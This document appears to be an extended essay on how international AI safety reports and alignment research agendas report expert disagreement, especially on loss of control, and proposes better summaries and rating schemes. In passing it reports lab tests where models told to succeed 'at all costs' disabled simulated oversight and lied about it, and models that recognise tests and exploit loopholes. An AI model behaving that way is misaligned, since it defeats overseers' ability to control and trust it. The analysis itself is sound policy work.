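A summary page has to make sense to someone who reads nothing else. The easiest improvement is to print both ends of the numerical range in the same sentence as every likelihood term. For low probabilities, the number should come first, because even readers who saw the IPCC's figures tended to overestimate the probability meant by "very unlikely". The writer also has to define the event. Budescu and colleagues warn that people may interpret the probability of a "large" and "abrupt" change differently because they have different ideas of what counts as one. "Major outage" or "loss of control" could cause the same problem.

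A panel can report a single range when its members' estimates overlap. Readers tolerate ranges well, and they are likely to choose the midpoint, which will then be close to what the members think. A panel split into two camps should report both positions and how many members hold each, even though stated disagreement hurts the experts' reputations more than a range does.

The writer can probably soften the damage by explaining why the question is hard. In the 12-to-8 case, the panel could add:

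> Nobody has yet tested the newest agents long enough in realistic conditions to settle this. All 20 of us nevertheless recommend that hospitals, banks and power companies keep a manual backup.

The first sentence gives readers a reason for the split other than incompetence, which the insurers tended to blame when experts disagreed about fire. The second sentence tells readers that the panel agrees on what they should do. The panel should include the second sentence only if all 20 members do agree, and it should not choose a recommendation so mild that agreement on it gives a false impression of unity.

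Lay readers and officials may need different versions. EFSA already prepares material for three levels of expertise. An AI panel could give both groups the two positions and the count, and add a chart of all 20 estimates for officials, since individual results helped the negotiators. The facts and proportions have to be the same in both versions, or the panel will repeat the mistake of the Iraq white paper.

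Finally, the panel should test the page before publishing it. It can give the draft to people who have not seen the rest of the report, take it away after a few minutes, and ask what probability the experts gave, how many of them disagreed, why they disagreed, and what the reader would do next. If a third of readers would make a particular mistake, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten testers will make it, so even a small trial will catch common mistakes. Some of the ten should be officials, because the Paris experiment showed that students can be a poor substitute. If several testers think the experts are evenly split when the count is 18 to 2, or can't say what the experts disagree about, the panel should rewrite the page.

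## How the international AI safety reports handle disagreement

The international AI safety reports openly acknowledge that their writers disagree. They explain less about what the disagreements are, and include almost nothing about how many writers hold each view. In one important case, a report describes a dispute in its body but omits it from the summary, the part a busy official is most likely to read.

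### Who may record a dissent

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for the first reports. Writers must state clearly where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". The chair chooses the writers and has the final say over a report's scope and wording.

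Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus. If the panel still disagrees, the chair makes the final decision, and dissenting members can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This is a clearer right to dissent than the IPCC gives its authors, but only the nominees have it. The writers and senior advisers include many of the people who know the evidence best, yet a writer who loses an argument about a sentence has no formal way to tell readers. The duty to acknowledge disagreement concerns the wider expert community, so writers can fulfil it without revealing how the report's own contributors are divided.

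These rules applied to the 2024 interim report and the first full report, and were to be reviewed before any later edition. According to the UK government (2025), the full report followed them. As of its last update in July 2025, the government's official notice about the report chaired by Bengio still stated that dissenters could have their views noted.

### Four reports and one dissenter

In the 2024 interim report, Bengio and his contributors explained that researchers were still working towards a consensus on the risks of advanced AI, so they offered a snapshot of scientific understanding and consensus, "or lack thereof". They wrote in the summary, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The UK government said the report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent".

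The 2025 edition, also chaired by Bengio, repeats the frank sentence almost unchanged near the front. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replaced it with half a sentence in the introduction, after the summary. They now write that contributors "differ on some points" but share a belief in constructive and transparent discussion. The new wording omits that some of the disputed questions are major. The contributors may have come to agree more, but the milder wording is poor evidence of that, because the same edition describes expert opinion on loss of control as varying greatly.

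The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Yet its members present their preliminary report as "a broad consensus" and affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. By "unilateral" they presumably meant "unanimous". "Broad" could mean that 38 of the 40 members agree with a particular finding, or that 25 do.

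| Report | How it describes agreement | What a contributor's name commits them to | Who has the last word | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, 2024 | Contributors "continue to disagree" | No particular finding | The chair | Nominees could add notes, and one did |
| Full report, 2025 | Contributors "continue to disagree" | No particular finding | The chair | Nominees could add notes, but there is no annex of dissents |
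| Second edition, 2026 | Contributors "differ on some points" | No particular finding | The writing team had "full discretion", and the chair has ultimate responsibility | The 2025 notice still mentioned notes, but there is no annex of dissents |
| UN Panel's preliminary report, 2026 | "Broad consensus" | Broad agreement, but not with every point | The Panel as a whole | No procedure described and no dissent recorded |

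According to the disclaimers in the first two reports, the text does not represent the views of the chair or any other individual. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues changed this to "does not necessarily represent". The change is sensible, since it was odd for a chair to control the wording of a report that officially did not represent his views. But an official still can't tell from the disclaimer which findings a particular contributor accepts.

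The lack of an annex in 2025 and 2026 shouldn't reassure anyone much. The 2025 panel had 33 members. If each had a one-in-ten chance of objecting strongly enough to ask for a note, and they decided independently, the chance that none would ask was about 3% (0.9 to the power of 33). So either the members had very few serious objections, or they treated a note as a last resort. The second seems more likely in a group whose report describes major disagreements.

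The format of the dissenting notes may discourage people from writing them. In 2024, the annex printed the dissenter's country beside his name. Several nominees worked for ministries, so a note about the evidence could easily have looked like a diplomatic protest. The right to add a note would be more useful if writers and advisers had it too, and if the notes didn't name a country.

The UN Panel's report does not explain how its members settle disputes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested including notes of dissenting opinions. It also proposed that an advisory council approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, and that the same majority be able to change individual passages. The researchers hoped this would encourage political support, and noted that the General Assembly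 also needs a two-thirds majority for its most important decisions.

Votes would at least have produced a count. The dissenting notes would have been worth adopting even without the council. A council that can rewrite findings to win political support might also remove an inconvenient one, and readers would then need the notes to learn what it had removed.

### One critic, and what came of his objections

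The dissenter in 2024 was Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In his first note, he called the tone of the interim report "excessively negative". The report states that the future of AI is not predetermined, but he thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He feared that this would weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

In his second note, he asked future editions to assess how AI affects education, democracy and the information people receive. He also wanted them to cover regulation, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a "significant omission".

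Neither note disputes a finding about AI. The criticism of the tone is also hard to answer because Seoighe did not identify any sentences he considered too gloomy, at least in the published version. Quoting a few would have let readers judge whether he was right.

Bengio printed the notes without a reply. In his own closing note, he wrote that balance had been especially important to him. He wanted the next report to be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were and more precise in its judgements on the state of the evidence. He had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but now invited them to submit evidence.

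The later reports partly answer Seoighe. The 2025 edition added a statement near the start that AI helps people and organisations most of the time and in most applications. This may have been a response to the complaint about tone, although the report does not present it as one.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, however, had a narrower scope. It concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and dropped several subjects covered in 2025, including bias, privacy and environmental impacts. The stated aim was to complement broader assessments such as the UN Panel's. The UN Panel did go on to discuss education, democracy and human rights impact assessments, which covered much of what Seoighe had asked for two years earlier.

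In 2024, a two-sentence reply in the annex would have helped readers by naming the requests the authors accepted and explaining why they rejected the others. Without one, readers can't tell whether the authors found an objection weak or ran out of time to consider it.

### The government that is missing from the list

Membership affects what "consensus" means, because people outside the group can neither agree nor object. The advisory panels of 2024 and 2025 both included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries with nominees on the panel, the same countries as in 2025 but without the United States. The word "including" introduces the list, so it may be incomplete, but it would be odd to omit only the United States.

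The United States also opposed the UN Panel. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The other 74 of the UN's 193 member states abstained or did not vote.

American scientists are well represented in both projects. The writing group for the 2026 edition includes researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The UN Panel has two members from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, which is the maximum for any country. A government's refusal to take part doesn't make scientific findings less accurate, and it may reflect the government's view of international institutions rather than of the evidence.

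The American government's absence still matters, for two reasons. First, the United States has more power over AI developers than any other country does. According to the UN Panel, it had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, and American institutions produced 59 notable models, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Second, the right to record a dissent has belonged to nominees. If the United States had no nominee in 2026, readers can't infer anything about its views from the lack of an American objection.

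To address this, writers should include a sentence near the front listing the invited governments that did not take part and any reasons they gave. An official would get quite different impressions from "experts from 29 countries" and "experts from 29 of the 30 countries invited, without the United States."

### How the dispute over loss of control disappeared from the summary

The chapter on loss of control in the 2026 edition handles disagreement fairly well. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given their potential severity. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and how people will deploy it.

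The reports then set out evidence on each. On capabilities, they describe laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about what they had done. But AI agents in 2025 still failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to run copies of themselves.

On behaviour, Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. An agent can therefore learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether the kinds of failures seen so far foreshadow worse ones.

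They think the danger in deployment depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources or copy its own weights, whereas a customer service chatbot could not.

The report also explains why some experts reject the most severe scenarios. Some expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, and others expect that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An official needs to know which of these a sceptic believes. If safety depends on monitoring, governments should make sure companies do it well, but if the abilities will never arise, the money spent on monitoring might be better spent elsewhere.

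The chapter's main weakness is that "some" and "others" could each mean a handful of people or nearly everyone. The two positions can also overlap. Someone who gives loss of control a 0.5% chance might call it implausible and still think it deserves attention, which would put them in both groups.

The executive summary omits both the positions and the three sources of the dispute. It defines loss of control, then says that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it but are improving in relevant areas. It adds that models are getting better at recognising tests and finding loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. All of this is consistent with the chapter, but someone who reads only the summary would not know that experts disagree about the risk.

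The definition is also looser in the summary. In the chapter, regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", while in the summary there is "no clear path" to regaining it. An incident that lasts an afternoon, with no clear path to regaining control for several hours, could meet the summary's definition but not the chapter's.

The 2024 interim report had a better summary on this point. It says that "experts disagree about how plausible loss-of-control scenarios are", about when they might happen, and about how hard it would be to prevent them. An official who read only the 2024 and 2026 summaries could conclude that the dispute had ended.

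### Labour markets show that there was room

Bengio and colleagues did say in their summary that economists disagree about how much AI will affect jobs. Some expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others argue that widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues also report that early studies found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

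Lack of space doesn't explain the difference. The summary's paragraph on jobs is 70 words long, including a 31-word sentence on the economists' dispute, and the paragraph on loss of control is 76. A similar sentence on loss of control could have replaced that paragraph's last one, about models that recognise tests, because the same point appears on the previous page in a list of recent developments.

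The reports' treatment of jobs has improved since 2024. The interim summary warned that many people could lose their jobs, then added that many economists expected new jobs to offset the losses, possibly completely. It did not mention economists who disagreed.

In the 2026 report's chapter on jobs, Bengio and colleagues explain that the dispute depends partly on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Even that year's summary leaves this reason out. The summary would have been better with it, because officials would then know what to watch for.

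It isn't clear why the report treats the two subjects differently. Economists belong to a recognised profession with published forecasts, so reporting that they disagree may feel safe. A dispute over human extinction is more awkward to summarise in a document that many governments support. But awkwardness is a poor reason to omit that dispute, because the stakes are higher than in the one over jobs.

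### The same two subjects in the UN report

The UN Panel's preliminary report has a similar imbalance. It states that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI systems receive more freedom to act, and that existing oversight can't manage this risk adequately. It warns that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage its risks may lead to catastrophe. It does not mention that some experts consider the severe scenarios implausible.

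They had access to an account of that dispute, since they cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report several times and Bengio co-chairs the Panel. Their examples of subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions include jobs but not loss of control.

Part of the difference may come from what each report means by loss of control. The Panel writes about losing control of "one or more AI agents", which could include a brief incident with a single agent. Few experts would call that implausible. But the preliminary report doesn't define the term, so a reader who compares it with the International AI Safety Report could wrongly infer that expert opinion had hardened between February and July. The Panel also had only three months to write, but a sentence on the disagreement would not have taken long.

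The Panel covers the economy in much more detail. It reports that conservative forecasters expect AI to add less than 1% to total factor productivity over ten years, while others expect it to make the economy 5–7% larger over the same period. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once AI does more than about 80% of tasks.

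The members understate the range of these forecasts when they describe it as "an order of magnitude". A tenfold rise is an increase of 900%, well over 100 times the increase of 7%. They also compare productivity with the size of the economy, and forecasts with a scenario that perhaps nobody considers likely. A reader can spot these problems because the figures are there, but could not check an unquantified statement about loss of control in the same way.

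The report also presents conflicting findings about jobs side by side. Employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members suggest that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. This way of documenting disagreement is especially useful because it gives both results and a possible reason for the difference.

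### What the forecasts and scenarios added

Bengio and colleagues added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to the 2026 edition, along with four scenarios they developed with the OECD. Bengio wrote in his foreword that these would help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

One forecast concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would answer 55% of its undergraduate-level problems correctly by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Five months after the report came out, the UN Panel gave the best score in 2026 as 88%. The Panel's figure covers the benchmark's first three tiers, so the two sets of problems may not match exactly, but the forecast already looks much too cautious. Readers could discover this only because the report gave a number and a date, rather than saying that AI "may continue to improve at mathematics".

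The most informative figures come from a pilot study on whether AI will speed up its own development. Researchers asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimate rose to 18%. The group isn't specified, but it must be the superforecasters, since the experts' median was already 20%.

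This passage is the report's best account of a disagreement, and the chapter on loss of control has nothing comparable. It names the two groups, shows how far apart they are, and identifies an event that would more than double the lower estimate. The experts might raise their estimate too, so readers would need their answer to the same conditional question to know how much of the gap would close.

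Two other figures in the section on future capabilities are harder to use. According to the key points, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. According to the main text, it would grow about 3,000-fold if the current trend continued. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, over three years in the first case (5 × 5 × 5 = 125) and five in the second (3,125). The difference seems to come from the number of years counted, but a reader could easily mistake it for a dispute between experts.

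Small differences in a growth rate can also hide large differences in the forecast. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. The UN Panel's members put the doubling time at between four and seven months. After four years, 30 minutes becomes about 58 hours (about seven working days) with a seven-month doubling time, and 2,048 hours (roughly a year of full-time work) with a four-month one. An official would learn more from those two results than from the range of doubling times.

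The OECD scenarios describe what AI might be like in 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its own mistakes | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
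| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work and sets its own course towards broad goals | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

These scenarios are much more concrete than a statement that the future is uncertain, and they give experts with different expectations something specific to argue about. Bengio and colleagues write that there is little expert consensus on which scenario is most likely. But they give no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the experts are all equally unsure or are confident of different scenarios.

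The survey of economists, which used three scenarios for AI progress, shows that asking experts for probabilities is feasible. The answers would need updating. The UN Panel still saw no slowdown in July 2026, so experts might by then have given "progress stalls" a lower chance.

The scenarios also cover only capabilities. The report could have included contributors' estimates of how likely loss of control would be in each scenario. Those estimates would have shown whether contributors disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance, or about how very capable AI would behave and whether people could contain it.

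### Rewriting the finding on loss of control

The following version of the summary's paragraph uses letters for the counts, because Bengio and colleagues give no figures for how opinion is divided:

> Experts disagree about the chance that people will lose control of AI systems and find regaining it extremely costly or impossible. In a private poll of N contributors, A put the chance of this happening by 2040 below 1%, B put it above 10%, and the rest gave estimates in between. Those with low estimates expect that AI will lack the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Those with high estimates, some of whom fear human extinction, cite tests in which models disabled simulated oversight when told to succeed "at all costs". All agree that the AI systems of late 2025 could not cause such a loss of control. In long trials that agents could not tell from real use,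 repeated evasion of oversight would lead those with low estimates to raise them, and repeated failure by stronger agents to evade it would lead those with high estimates to lower them.

The first sentence states the disagreement because some readers will read no further, and a journalist may quote only that sentence. It also includes the chapter's stricter definition, which excludes short incidents that people stop.

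The poll replaces the phrase "varies greatly". Its question specifies a date, because a 5% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2100 are very different claims. The poll is private because some contributors work for governments or AI companies and might not want their estimates known. Having thresholds matters more than which ones the panel picks, but it should choose them before it sees the answers.

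No published figure can fill the blanks. The closest may be the extinction estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament, but people can lose control of AI without dying out, and the forecasters did not write this report. The sentence refers to contributors because the poll would show how they are divided, not how the whole field is.

The reasons for this wording come from the chapter. The phrase "at all costs" is included in fairness to the sceptics, who could object that the researchers had practically invited the model to misbehave. "Some of whom fear human extinction" shows how bad the worst outcome could be without attributing that fear to everyone with a high estimate. The summary leaves that outcome out.

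The sentence about current systems keeps the original's main point of agreement but adds a date. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and an official may read it a year later, after several new models have come out. Without the date, "current systems" would seem to include those models. The poll should check this claim too, and if even two contributors reject it, "all" has to become "nearly all".

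The last sentence names a test and what each result would mean. It calls for trials that agents can't tell from real use, because good behaviour would not reassure someone who thinks the agent has recognised the test. It also calls for stronger agents, since repeated failure by weak ones would show very little. But the sentence is only a proposal until the contributors have seen it. Some concerned participants in the eight-week project would have been reassured if dangerous abilities had been discovered, so the panel would have to ask each group how much each result would change its view, and in which direction, and print the sentence only if the answers supported it.

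The new paragraph is about 50 words longer than the original. Cutting two sentences near the start of the summary would recover most of that space. They describe who guided the report and the writers' full discretion over its content, which "About this Report" already covers.

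## How multi-author alignment agendas handle disagreement

People who write an assessment tell governments what is known about a risk, while people who write a research agenda recommend research to reduce it. An agenda's co-authors can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about which work to fund first, and readers can learn little from most published agendas about whether they disagree.

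### Why everyone can sign a list

Suppose ten researchers write an agenda together. Each adds a favourite project, and nobody deletes anyone else's. All ten can sign the list, even if each of them thinks the other nine projects are a waste of money. A reader would assume that all ten researchers supported every project, when each project had only one supporter.

Real agendas aren't this bad, but their writers face similar incentives. Because the list has no budget, adding a project barely affects the other writers, while deleting one means an argument with a colleague. Rival priorities also stand out less in an agenda than contradictory forecasts would in an assessment, because they just make the list longer.

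A multi-author alignment agenda usually starts with a few researchers who invite others, whereas governments nominate some of the people who review the international AI safety reports. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless has little reason to accept an invitation, so agreement among those who take part is weak evidence of agreement in the wider field.

### What a name on the Singapore Consensus means

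*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a process much like the second edition's, except that a planning committee of eight senior researchers prepared the draft. All eight also sat on the steering committee in 2026.

Both editions give the number of participants and countries, but no rule for deciding whom to invite. The 2025 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with academics, officials and campaigners. In 2026, people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group joined, and the number of countries rose from 11 to 13.

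In both years, contributors expressed their views "in their individual capacities", and these views "do not necessarily reflect those of their affiliated organisations". This disclaimer protects employers. The writers describe the people listed as conference participants who contributed, and don't state that they approved the final version. As in the International AI Safety Report, a name therefore shows little more than that someone took part, though a reader could easily take the disclaimer to mean that the text reflects the views of each person listed.

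Both editions aim to collect "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann admit that not all contributors agree "on how to best prioritize the research objectives". That is a serious qualification for a document about priorities, and the 2025 edition has nothing like it. Casper and Mindermann don't explain which objectives the contributors disagree about, or how many disagree. The executive summary omits the qualification and reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities".

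A note for policymakers in the same edition lists about 35 priorities in seven areas, ranging from cyberattacks to mental health. It doesn't rank them, so an official with enough money for only five would get no help in choosing.

### What changed between the editions

The writers changed their treatment of several research directions between 2025 and 2026.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
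|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of loss of control | "lack of expert consensus", with three positions | No mention of the split; assessing the risk is more prediction than empirical science |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model functions internally) | Uniquely able to assess a model's internal reasoning, but still has to beat simpler methods | Unclear whether it has much unique practical value |
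| Scalable oversight (using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones) | A research priority | Still a priority, but "not uniquely useful for safety" |
| Corrigibility (making agents accept shutdown or new goals) | Has its own entry | No entry in the main report |
| AI that is safe by design | Has its own section | Part of a section on verification |
| Helping society withstand AI incidents | Part of the chapter on control | One of four main areas |

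The 2025 edition handled disagreement about loss of control better. Tegmark and colleagues quoted the International AI Safety Report's description of the range of expert opinion and argued that this range showed the need for better ways to assess the risk. That argument suits a research agenda because it treats the disagreement as a reason to do the research.

In 2026, Casper and Mindermann dropped the passage. They mention "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species online, but don't say how many scientists share them. Evidence of AI systems undermining human control had grown by then, so opinion may have shifted. But the International AI Safety Report published that February still described expert opinion on the subject as varying greatly.

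The new passage on interpretability is more useful. In it, the main goal of safety-focused interpretability work is to find out "if and how" new techniques improve on existing ones. An enthusiast and a sceptic can both honestly support that comparison, since each expects the results to favour their view. A funder shouldn't take this as agreement on the rest of the field's budget.

On scalable oversight, Casper and Mindermann warn against "safetywashing", which is presenting work as safety research when it has no net benefit for safety. They point out that better oversight methods could also help developers build AI that people can't reliably monitor. The same section recommends scalable oversight, so readers see both the recommendation and a strong objection to it, but they can't tell whether two contributors or 50 share the objection.

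Most sections of the 2026 edition open with a box listing recent developments, advantages and challenges. The writers therefore had to say something against each direction as well as for it, so readers can at least see that there are two sides. Agenda writers could copy this format even if they change nothing else.

The removals are harder to interpret. Corrigibility no longer has an entry, although the companion report on AI agents includes "interruptibility" among its ten principles. Safe-by-design methods no longer have a separate section. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied corrigibility, contributed in 2025 but not in 2026. The same is true of David Dalrymple, lead author of a well-known paper on AI with safety guarantees.

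Their absence may have mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote that paper with Dalrymple and were all on the 2026 steering committee. The writers may have needed the space, or the contributors may have become less hopeful about these methods. The executive summary's list of key updates covers only what the writers added or emphasised. With one line about each removal, readers would have known whether the experts had changed their minds.

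### Three other agendas

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews what the field should do next. Its nearly 30 authors, including several from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe it as "a synthesis of their views by Apollo Research on behalf of Schmidt Sciences". They add that the perspectives in it "do not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author" or their employers.

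This disclaimer goes further than the Singapore one because it covers the individuals as well as their employers. It fairly describes a text that combines many people's opinions. But the review is meant to identify problems that the field might benefit from prioritising, and Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy that funds research. A funder reading the review can't safely attribute any recommendation to any of the advisers.

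The introduction lists five practical goals without ranking them. They include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and extracting scientific knowledge from them. A researcher who worries mainly about deceptive AI would probably rank monitoring well above extracting knowledge, while a biologist might do the opposite.

Stephen Casper's name is on both this review and the 2026 Singapore text that questions how useful interpretability is in practice. The two are compatible because someone can help list a field's problems without expecting anyone to solve them. So a reader who took his name on the review as support for more interpretability research could be wrong.

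*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Krueger, 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, with co-authors from over 20 institutions. Symbols beside the names mark who made a "major contribution" and who had an "advisory role", as Krueger did. Similar symbols could show which authors would fund each challenge.

Tegmark and colleagues used this agenda as a source for the first Singapore Consensus, so a topic that appears in both may not have two independent endorsements.

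*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is the most candid of these documents. It came out of a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk modelling, which means estimating the probability and size of a harm by tracing the steps that lead to it. The paper attributes many opinions to the participants and describes how much support those opinions had.

| Question | What the participants thought |
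|---|---|
| Should tests of AI capabilities fit specific risk scenarios? | "broad agreement" that they should |
| Does the field need one risk model or several? | "emerging consensus" on several |
| Are more detailed models worth building? | Scepticism, because the data are poor |
| Can AI systems stand in for human experts when estimating risks? | Some concerns, but also a strong desire to find out |
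| How often should modellers update their models? | No consensus on how often, but general agreement that new evidence should prompt an update |

Readers can tell from this which questions are open. Jackson and colleagues also try to separate questions that lack data from those that involve a conceptual disagreement or an institutional obstacle. This distinction is useful to funders, because paying for more data will help with the first kind but may do nothing for the others.

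They also have the clearest endorsement rule: "All authors reviewed and approved the final manuscript." That covers the 11 authors, not everyone at the workshop. The paper's authors include developers of both rival modelling methods it compares. Jackson helped to create one, which uses networks of linked probabilities. The paper lists three drawbacks of that method straight after describing it, but includes no such list in its description of the other.

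The paper's main omission is how many participants held each view. "Some participants" could mean three of the 22 or ten, and a show of hands would have provided the number. The paper ends with 15 research priorities under five headings, but ranks almost none of them. The exception is a pair of studies of AI systems as stand-ins for experts, with comparing different AI models given "primary importance" and comparing ways of prompting them given "secondary importance".

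The participants also discussed whether AI needs something like the IPCC. They expected broad participation to make such a body more legitimate, but also to make consensus harder to reach and give members more chances to apply pressure. A conference of over 100 people, some of them from competing companies, faces the same trade-off when it writes an agenda.

### Should an agenda leave the disputes out?

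One good reason to leave disagreements out of an agenda is to make coordination easier. Casper and Mindermann look for "areas of mutual interest", where competing companies or countries lose little by working together, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. A company can help build a shared database of AI incidents without taking a position on loss of control. If the agenda recorded every dispute about the larger dangers, some companies might refuse to let their employees put their names on it.

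Another is funding. The Singapore organisers wanted to increase investment in safety research, and governments may hesitate to fund a field whose experts can't agree on what it needs. A joint list can benefit even groups that dislike parts of it. If it raises the total budget from $100 million to $150 million, a group whose share falls from 20% to 15% still gets $22.5 million instead of $20 million.

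Agendas also help people use words the same way. Researchers use "alignment", for instance, in several incompatible ways. The 2026 edition defines 16 terms and explains that the definitions only show how it uses the words, not how everyone should. A glossary is useful even to people who would have chosen other definitions.

Ranking research too early is also risky. Few people can predict which research will succeed, and a low rating in a prominent document could end a small field before anyone has tested its ideas.

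The main argument against leaving disputes out is that funders can't see which lines of work some of the authors think are futile. If a funder divides $30 million equally among 30 directions, and most of the authors privately expect ten of those directions to fail, $10 million goes to those ten. The funder might still want to support a few of them as long shots, but should do so knowingly. Students who choose a thesis topic from the list have even more at stake, because they may spend years on it.

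Leaving disputes out also distorts later agendas, because their writers start from earlier ones. A research direction that one enthusiast added in 2024 can appear in three more documents by 2026 and seem like an established priority, although nobody else supported it.

The case for leaving disagreement out is strongest for glossaries and shared infrastructure, where people need to agree on something and the choice itself matters less. It is much weaker for priorities. A united front may help enlarge the budget, but whoever divides it needs to know what the authors really think. The joint *AI 2027* article lists points of agreement and explains where each one stops. Agenda writers can do something similar with numbers, without changing the agreed text.

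### Publishing the ratings

Before they finish an agenda, the authors can privately rate every direction on two questions:

- **Importance:** If this research succeeded, how much would it reduce the risk of severe harm from AI? The scale runs from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (a great deal).
- **Tractability:** How likely is it that $25 million over three years would produce something usable? The scale runs from 1 (under 10%) to 5 (over 90%).

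The table shows how many of ten imaginary authors gave each rating to three invented directions.

| Direction | Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared database of AI incidents | Importance | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| | Tractability | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Detecting deception from a model's internal activity | Importance | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 |
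| | Tractability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Tests that agents can't tell from real use | Importance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| | Tractability | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

The database and the deception detector have the same mean importance rating, 3, but publishing only the means would hide how differently the ten authors rated them. All ten think the database would be moderately useful, while eight think the detector would be either almost worthless or extremely valuable, and nobody rated it a 3.

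The difference should affect what a funder does next. Suppose, for simplicity, that either project would succeed, that each point of importance is worth $10 million, and that the funder thinks each author is equally likely to be right. Each project is then worth $30 million on average and costs $25 million, for an expected gain of $5 million.

Now suppose that a small pilot study could show which authors were right, so that the funder could cancel a project worth less than it costs:

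- **Deception detector:** There is a 40% chance of gaining $25 million, a 10% chance of gaining $15 million, and a 50% chance of cancelling. The expected gain is 0.4 × 25 + 0.1 × 15 = $11.5 million.
- **Database:** There is a 20% chance of gaining $15 million, a 60% chance of gaining $5 million, and a 20% chance of cancelling. The expected gain is 0.2 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = $6 million.

A pilot study of the detector would be worth up to $6.5 million, but a pilot of the database would be worth only $1 million. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a pilot is generally more valuable when experts are split between extremes, because its result is more likely to change the decision.

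Nearly all the authors think the realistic tests are important, but six doubt that anyone can build them and four are fairly confident that it can be done. The funder should ask the four how they would build one and the six what they expect to go wrong, rather than ask for more reasons why the tests matter.

The authors should also publish a one-sentence explanation from each side. Those who rate the detector highly might write that a deceptive agent could behave well in every test, so researchers have to look inside it. Those who rate it low might reply that simple monitors of an agent's actions would catch the same cases for much less money. A pilot study could then run both methods on agents trained to deceive.

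The ratings would be more reliable if authors could answer "don't know", since an expert on incident reporting may have no useful opinion about a model's internal activity. Generous authors may give everything a 5, so the organisers could also make them choose by asking each author to divide an imaginary $100 million among the directions.

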